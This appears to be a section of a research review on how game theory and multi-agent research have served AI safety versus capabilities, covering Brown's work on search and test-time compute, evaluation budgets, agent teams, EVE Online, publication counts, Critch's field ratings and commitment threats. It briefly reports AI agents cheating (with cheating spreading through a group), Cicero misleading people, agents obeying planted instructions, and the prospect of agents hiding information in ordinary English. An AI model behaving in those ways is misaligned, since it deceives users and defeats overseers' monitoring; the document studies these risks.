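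Game theory makes no prediction about a player who neither gains nor loses by sharing, because every choice is a best response. The researchers broke the tie by paying a $1,000 bonus for each piece sent, a tenth of the value of a task. This nearly tripled o3's output, but only to about half of the maximum. Stating the best policy in the instructions nearly doubled GPT-5-mini's output. Hiding the other agents' earnings helped several models but made Claude Sonnet 4 about 15% worse. All eight models date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

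### Game theorists and their tools

A minority of the people behind this work are game theorists, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's report has the most. Its advisers included Vincent Conitzer and Georgios Piliouras, who had worked on cycles in self-play and on debate, and Michael Wellman, who had commented on Pluribus, was a major contributor. Joel Leibo, who had studied agents fighting over apples in 2017, worked on that report and on "Virtual Agent Economies". Matija Franklin contributed to the foundation's report from University College London and was at DeepMind for both market papers. Sébastien Krier was a core contributor to DeepMind's April 2025 plan, which left these harms out. He also co-wrote the foundation's report and "Distributional AGI Safety", which proposes a way to deal with them.

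The tools come mainly from economics. The market papers use auctions, taxes on harm to others and the theory of how bad products drive out good ones when buyers can't tell them apart. The benchmarks use the oldest parts of game theory. Cobben and colleagues checked their stories against T > R > P > S, the condition that defines the prisoner's dilemma. Their mediator and Yadav and colleagues' bonus are textbook ways of changing a game's outcome.

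The methods that won at poker, Stratego and Diplomacy hardly appear in this research. They need a fixed list of players and actions, or millions of practice games against known opponents. Tomašev and colleagues write in "Virtual Agent Economies" that techniques developed for small groups of agents, or for agents whose training the researchers control, may not work in a huge network of agents with many owners.

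Some earlier results would be useful for testing the new proposals. "Distributional AGI Safety" relies on reputation and would quickly shut out any agent that breaks trust. In DeepMind's 2022 Diplomacy experiments, the threat of punishment stopped deterring agents late in the game, and an agent about to leave a market is in the same position. Tying each agent to a legal owner should help if the owner has other agents in the market and so still has a reputation to lose, but not if the owner has only one agent or plans to close the business.

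## Whether the work has served safety or capabilities

Evidence on whether this research has served safety or capabilities includes the researchers' later jobs, the papers their companies published and the products that use their ideas. Each record is incomplete, partly because companies publish little about how they improve their best models.

### Where the researchers went

The 2022 Cicero paper (Bakhtin et al.) has 26 authors. The best known, Noam Brown, moved from Meta to OpenAI. On his web page, he describes his work there as "multi-step reasoning, self-play, and multi-agent AI". In 2025 he worked with Alex Wei and Sheryl Hsu on an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. They chose general reasoning methods over tools built for mathematics.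 Wei appears to be the Alexander Wei on Cicero's author list.

Anton Bakhtin went to Anthropic and later to Meta's superintelligence team, according to IQ.wiki's *Anton Bakhtin*, an undated online encyclopaedia entry and therefore weak evidence. Gabriele Farina and Athul Paul Jacob worked with a group at MIT to apply Cicero's penalty formula to question answering. Lerer describes his recent work as machine learning for biology, done partly with Meta's protein team, but the newest paper on his page is from 2022.

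Two of these six authors, and probably a third, went on to build general language models, two worked with a university group, and one worked on biology. None is known to have taken a safety post. Six people out of 26 are too few to estimate a rate, and famous researchers are the easiest to trace. At DeepMind, Marc Lanctot had turned to language models by 2024, and Thore Graepel is also a trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation.

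Geoffrey Irving made the clearest move into safety work, going from DeepMind to the UK AI Security Institute and then to a nonprofit. But he had already proposed debate as a safety method at OpenAI in 2018, so game research didn't bring him to the subject.

### Search moves into language models

Brown's career is the best-documented link between game research and more capable general models. His poker programs played better when they had more time to compute before each move. He joined OpenAI to apply this work to language models, and one result was o1, which works through a problem at length before it answers, according to The Decoder's *What comes after o1*. Researchers call the computation a model uses to answer, rather than to train, test-time compute.

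Poker research deserves only part of the credit for o1, and OpenAI might well have built the model without a poker researcher. In a June 2025 Latent Space podcast interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown said he had expected reasoning models to take a long time until Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, persuaded him that they might not be so hard. Latent Space also repeats an unconfirmed account that Sutskever had been exploring test-time compute since 2021.

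Equilibrium methods have influenced language models much less than search has. Brown explains why by comparing language models with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo learned from human games and then searched ahead during play, and its successors used self-play to go far beyond human ability. Language models have been through something like the first two stages. But the guarantee behind self-play holds only in two-player zero-sum games, and Brown expects self-play to produce strange behavior in a subject like maths, where a purely defensive strategy is no use. SPIRAL gives some reason to doubt this, since it improved models' general problem-solving through zero-sum language games.

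Brown has also lost interest in extending poker methods to games with far more hidden information. He would rather improve general reasoning, and he expects a model with better general reasoning to play the card game Magic: The Gathering at a superhuman level one day, without special training. In No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), he said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could write nearly all of a poker solver with some steering. He wouldn't be surprised if, within a year, a model could do the equivalent of his whole doctoral thesis from a single request. But he said GPT-5.5 still couldn't invent a better algorithm than the published ones, even with a lot of time. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has found better versions of counterfactual regret minimisation, but it had an automatic score to guide it.

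### What safety got from the same work

Brown does see a benefit for safety. He told Latent Space that many safety researchers liked Cicero because its planner let them see what it was trying to do and gave its designers more control than they would have over a language model working alone.

The control was real but covered only the orders for the current turn. Reasoning models have no separate planner, so the feature that appealed to safety researchers hasn't carried over in the form they liked.

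Brown's work on search has also led him to criticize how AI companies test models for danger. Before releasing a model, companies check whether it could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon. Brown says they designed many of these checks when extra test-time compute made little difference. GPT-3 could do hardly more with $10 million of computation than with $10. A current model can do much more with $10,000 than with $10, but most company policies don't specify which budget to use in the test. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at a machine learning conference, Brown added that multi-agent methods also raise performance as the budget grows. A test of one agent on a small budget could therefore miss a danger that appears when many agents work for a week.

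Brown proposes plotting performance against computation, measuring the curve as far as the budget allows, and projecting the rest. He told No Priors that the UK AI Security Institute had found models still improving after 100 million tokens. Nobody has done much research on how reliable such projections are, and a dangerous ability could appear suddenly beyond the measured range. Brown also called the habit of publishing a single score per test a "bad equilibrium". Researchers at the companies agree that the scores mislead, but each company publishes them because the others do.

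### Many agents with one owner

OpenAI's multi-agent group has had capability aims from the start. When the group was recruiting soon after o1 appeared, Brown wrote, "We view multi-agent as a path to even better AI reasoning." By June 2025 he was calling the group's name a misnomer, because it was also trying to get models to think for hours or days instead of minutes.

Brown bases his case for using many agents on human history. Stone Age people had much the same brains as people today, but no semiconductors or nuclear reactors. Those came from billions of people cooperating and competing over thousands of years, and Brown thinks large numbers of AI agents could build up knowledge in the same way. Human history also includes wars and cartels, so the analogy is a reason to study how agents treat one another as well as how much they can produce together.

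In 2026 Brown said that multi-agent research was still "just scratching the surface" and was hard to do without the most advanced models. If he is right, safety researchers outside the companies have a problem, because the behavior they most need to study may not appear in the models they can afford to run by the thousand.

Companies are already using multi-agent coordination. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Agent Post-Training, Personality* includes "multi-agent coordination" in the work of the team that trains the agents behind ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. In *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems*, written for the investment firm Amplify Partners, Virani (2026) reports that OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, on 1 September 2026. The agents returned an answer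 88 hours later, though people disagree about how much OpenAI relied on mathematicians for its starting point. If all the agents ran throughout, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, or about a century for a single agent.

Virani argues that the main reason to use many agents is to save time. In an early design, a lead agent divides a task among several others, which work separately and report back. He cites an Anthropic system of this kind that outperformed a single agent by 90.2%, although vague instructions from the lead agent caused the others to repeat one another's work. Brown cautions that running a model five times and keeping the best answer also raises its score, so such a comparison shows an advantage for the team only if the single agent had the same amount of computation.

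Agents that share an owner and a goal have no conflict of interest, so much of game theory doesn't apply to them. They can still coordinate badly, and Virani expects older multi-agent research to become useful as companies train whole teams together. One of his examples is credit assignment, which means working out which agents contributed to a shared result. If ten agents all get the same reward for a proof, the one that found the key step gets no more than one that did nothing. A possible remedy is to reward each agent for how much it improved the result, much as the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction charges each advertiser for the loss its presence causes the others.

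Virani also expects a safety problem. If training rewards agents for messages that help the team succeed, they may learn to hide information in ordinary English.

### DeepMind and EVE Online

DeepMind's newest game project is also mainly about capabilities. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, August 2026) describes a research partnership with Fenris Creations, which develops EVE Online. Thousands of players have shared the space game's single universe since 2003, running its economy, forming alliances and fighting wars. The partnership is meant to produce agents that can keep learning without forgetting, remember events over long periods, plan over months or years, and handle cooperation, competition and negotiation on a large scale. These abilities are central to DeepMind's wider effort to build systems that learn continuously and at an accelerating rate.

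The researchers will begin with an offline copy of EVE Online. They will then move to EVE Frontier, a related game in which people and agents would share a world. They will consider the live version of EVE Online only once the agents are mature. Hilmar Pétursson, the head of Fenris Creations, hopes the work will show how people and AI can coexist before they face the same questions in real life.

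Starting offline protects the players but doesn't by itself make the project a study of harm between agents. The offline copy could be a good place for such a study, because researchers could add agents that commit fraud or fix prices and see whether the others notice, which would be impractical in a real market. Moufarek and Bolton describe no such experiments and haven't yet reported results from agents playing the game. The partnership's first product for players is an assistant that uses Gemini to help new pilots.

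### What the companies published

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is the most direct attempt to count safety research at AI companies. It sorts 80 papers on safe AI development, published by Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, into the category that best fits each. The largest category was improving human feedback, which includes debate, with 31 papers. None of the 80 was mainly about multi-agent safety.

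Delaney and colleagues say that this understates DeepMind's work. They searched the companies' websites, as well as papers that had certain words in the title and a first author at one of the companies. This search missed Melting Pot, for example. They also left out Meta, Microsoft and the rest of Google. A count of zero in a small sample can also be partly luck. If 2% of company safety papers were about multi-agent safety, a random sample of 80 would contain none about 20% of the time.

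A later count suggests that 2% is about right for the wider field. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, covers 55,794 papers accepted at three large machine learning conferences since 2019. A language model read each title and abstract and classified 2,328 papers as safety research. Of these, 45 (about 2%) were on multi-agent safety and 164 were on scalable oversight. The count includes university papers as well as company ones, and it leaves out work that never reached those conferences, which is a large part of safety research. Each paper also got only one topic, so a paper on collusion between debaters might have counted as oversight.

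Such counts can't show how companies divide their effort between safety and capabilities. Finke tried to measure this in *How much of AI labs' research is safety* by having a language model sort the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind. Commenters objected that companies rarely publish research that improves their best models, so safety makes up a larger share of their published research than of all their research. DeepMind also publishes a lot of science that has little to do with safety or capabilities, which makes its safety share look smaller.

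Delaney and colleagues also looked at incentives, asking whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Multi-agent safety does badly on the first two. Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies' agents cause harm together than when one company's model does, and a regulator would find it hard to write a rule. Companies that wanted to test their agents together might also worry about competition law. The incentive from usefulness is stronger because customers want agents that work well with others.

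Given these incentives, companies will probably make their own agents cooperate without encouragement, but do less to prevent harm between agents with different owners. Delaney and colleagues predicted that this research might progress slowly without outside funding. Google DeepMind's joint 2026 call for proposals, which funds researchers outside the company, is partly a response to that gap.

### Critch's ratings

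In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), the AI researcher Andrew Critch considered which fields were worth joining. He rated ten fields by how much they help prevent risks as serious as human extinction, how much they teach people about those risks, and how neglected they were or would be by 2030. He called the scores "entirely subjective".

| Field | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
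|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent foundations, including game theory | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

*Five of Critch's ten fields. All scores are out of 10.*

Critch rated multi-agent reinforcement learning low because he thought its most likely use was helping companies deploy "fleets of rapidly interacting machines". He saw most promise in research that gets separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, since this could prevent destructive conflict. But machines that cooperate faster and better with each other than with people could gradually displace people. Six years later, his forecast about the main use looks right, because OpenAI's 10,000 agents are such a fleet and the work on teams of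 agents is mostly about making them more productive.

He calculated that if people perform an AI operation a million times, each one must be 99.99994% safe for there to be even a 55% chance that none causes a disaster. The calculation treats the failures as independent, but copies of one model may fail together, as DeepMind's cheating agents did.

Computational social choice is the study of algorithms for making group decisions, and Critch includes mechanism design and algorithmic game theory in it. His case for the field begins with a forecast that companies will sell AI systems that do what their users want, and that widespread use of these systems will make events move too fast for anyone to follow. Society will then need algorithms that hold other algorithms to account, he argues, and somebody must decide beforehand what rules they should enforce.

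Critch thinks research also affects which laws are politically possible. Governments rarely require something that looks technically impossible. If a method for meeting a rule is ten years away, companies can call the rule unreasonable, but this is harder once the method exists. Research on how agents could prove their identity or put up deposits could make it easier to require these measures by law, even if no company adopts them voluntarily.

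The ratings apply to whole fields, but each field contains work with very different purposes. Mechanism design belongs to one of Critch's highest-rated fields, yet companies have used it mainly to sell advertisements. Melting Pot, a test of how agents treat strangers, came out of multi-agent reinforcement learning. Whether work serves safety or capabilities depends more on the researchers' purpose and who uses the result than on the field.

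Critch, who gives preference learning a low score, thinks it mostly helps companies launch products sooner, and he makes the same criticism of AI alignment in general. He argues that if an AI system reliably does what its owner wants, companies will deploy it faster, and society will have less time to agree on rules. *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, which covers a longer report by Critch and David Krueger, also notes that many of the research directions in that report could speed up the arrival of dangerous systems.

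Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety technique, as Delaney and colleagues point out, and it also made models more helpful to users. Debate could also make models more useful if it works, since people would trust them with harder tasks.

Whether this counts against debate depends on where the main danger lies. Someone who expects it to come from a single system that its developer can't supervise will see debate as one of game theory's most useful contributions. Critch worries more about many systems that each obey their owners, and debate does little to address that.

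### Skills that also serve threats

The Cooperative AI Foundation wants to advance helpful skills faster than harmful ones, and Dafoe and colleagues expect that gains in coercive skill will tend to cancel out. The ability to make commitments is a problem for both ideas.

Suppose Alice and Bob can share ten chips if they agree on a split, and get nothing if they don't. If neither can make a binding promise, they might well settle on five each. Suppose instead that Alice alone can publicly bind herself to refuse anything less than eight. Bob's best response is to accept two. If both can do this and both demand eight, they can't agree and both get nothing. In this case, giving both of them the ability doesn't cancel the harm.

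Dafoe and colleagues suggested that contracts may favour cooperation, because everyone involved has to consent. But Alice could also use a contract to threaten Bob, by promising Carol 9 chips if Alice ever accepts less than 8 from him. Carol has nothing to lose by signing. If Alice then accepted 5 chips, she would have to pay Carol and end up with −4, so Bob has to take her threat to refuse seriously. Alice and Carol both consented to the contract, but Bob, whom it hurts, was not a party to it.

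A court or a market operator could refuse to enforce contracts like Alice's. The contract tool is safe only if somebody designs good rules for it, which is a task for mechanism design. Contracts also caused extra crashes in GT-HARMBENCH's games of Chicken, which is another reason to want such rules.

These examples show that cooperative skills can serve threats as well as price-fixing, but not how often they would. Researchers could help measure this by training a model on cooperative tasks and then testing whether it had also become better at threatening people or fixing prices. If it had, that kind of training couldn't advance cooperation ahead of these harmful skills. Results from GT-HARMBENCH and the Concordia contest can't show whether this happens, because they mostly measure gains to the players.

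### The lines of work compared

The table counts only uses that researchers or companies have demonstrated.

| Line of work | Use for capabilities | Use for safety | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search advertising auctions | Large revenue, but no direct gain in AI ability | None | Strong for revenue |
| Equilibrium computation and search | Expert or superhuman play at poker and Stratego; search influenced reasoning models | Some strategies that people can read, though nobody has tested this as a safeguard | Strong for games; interviews and press reports for reasoning models |
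| Cooperation between learning agents | Little outside test games | Tests with unfamiliar partners, such as Melting Pot and Concordia | Moderate; simple games, and one language model in Concordia |
| Diplomacy agents | Negotiation in English, with results in the top 10% of an online league | Records of how a planning agent misled people | Strong for play; disputed for honesty |
| Decoding as a game | Better answers from 2023 models, almost no gain for newer ones | Less than a point on a test of common misconceptions | Weak for safety |
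| Preference training as a game | Higher win rates, mostly with AI judges | None shown where raters can't check the answers | Moderate; fairly small models |
| Debate and prover-verifier games | More readable maths solutions, at some cost in accuracy | More accurate judgements, mainly when the debaters have information that the judge lacks | Moderate; results for weak judges vary |
| Auctions and markets for AI agents | A trial of advertisements written by several bidders | Evidence that agents accept early offers and obey planted instructions | Moderate; simulations with 2025 models |
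| Teams of agents with one owner | Faster work on large problems | A case in which cheating spread through a group | Company claims for speed; a single run for cheating |
| Rules for agents with different owners | Better joint results in simulated dilemmas | Higher cooperation with a mediator, but more crashes with contracts | Weak; rules given only as text in a prompt |
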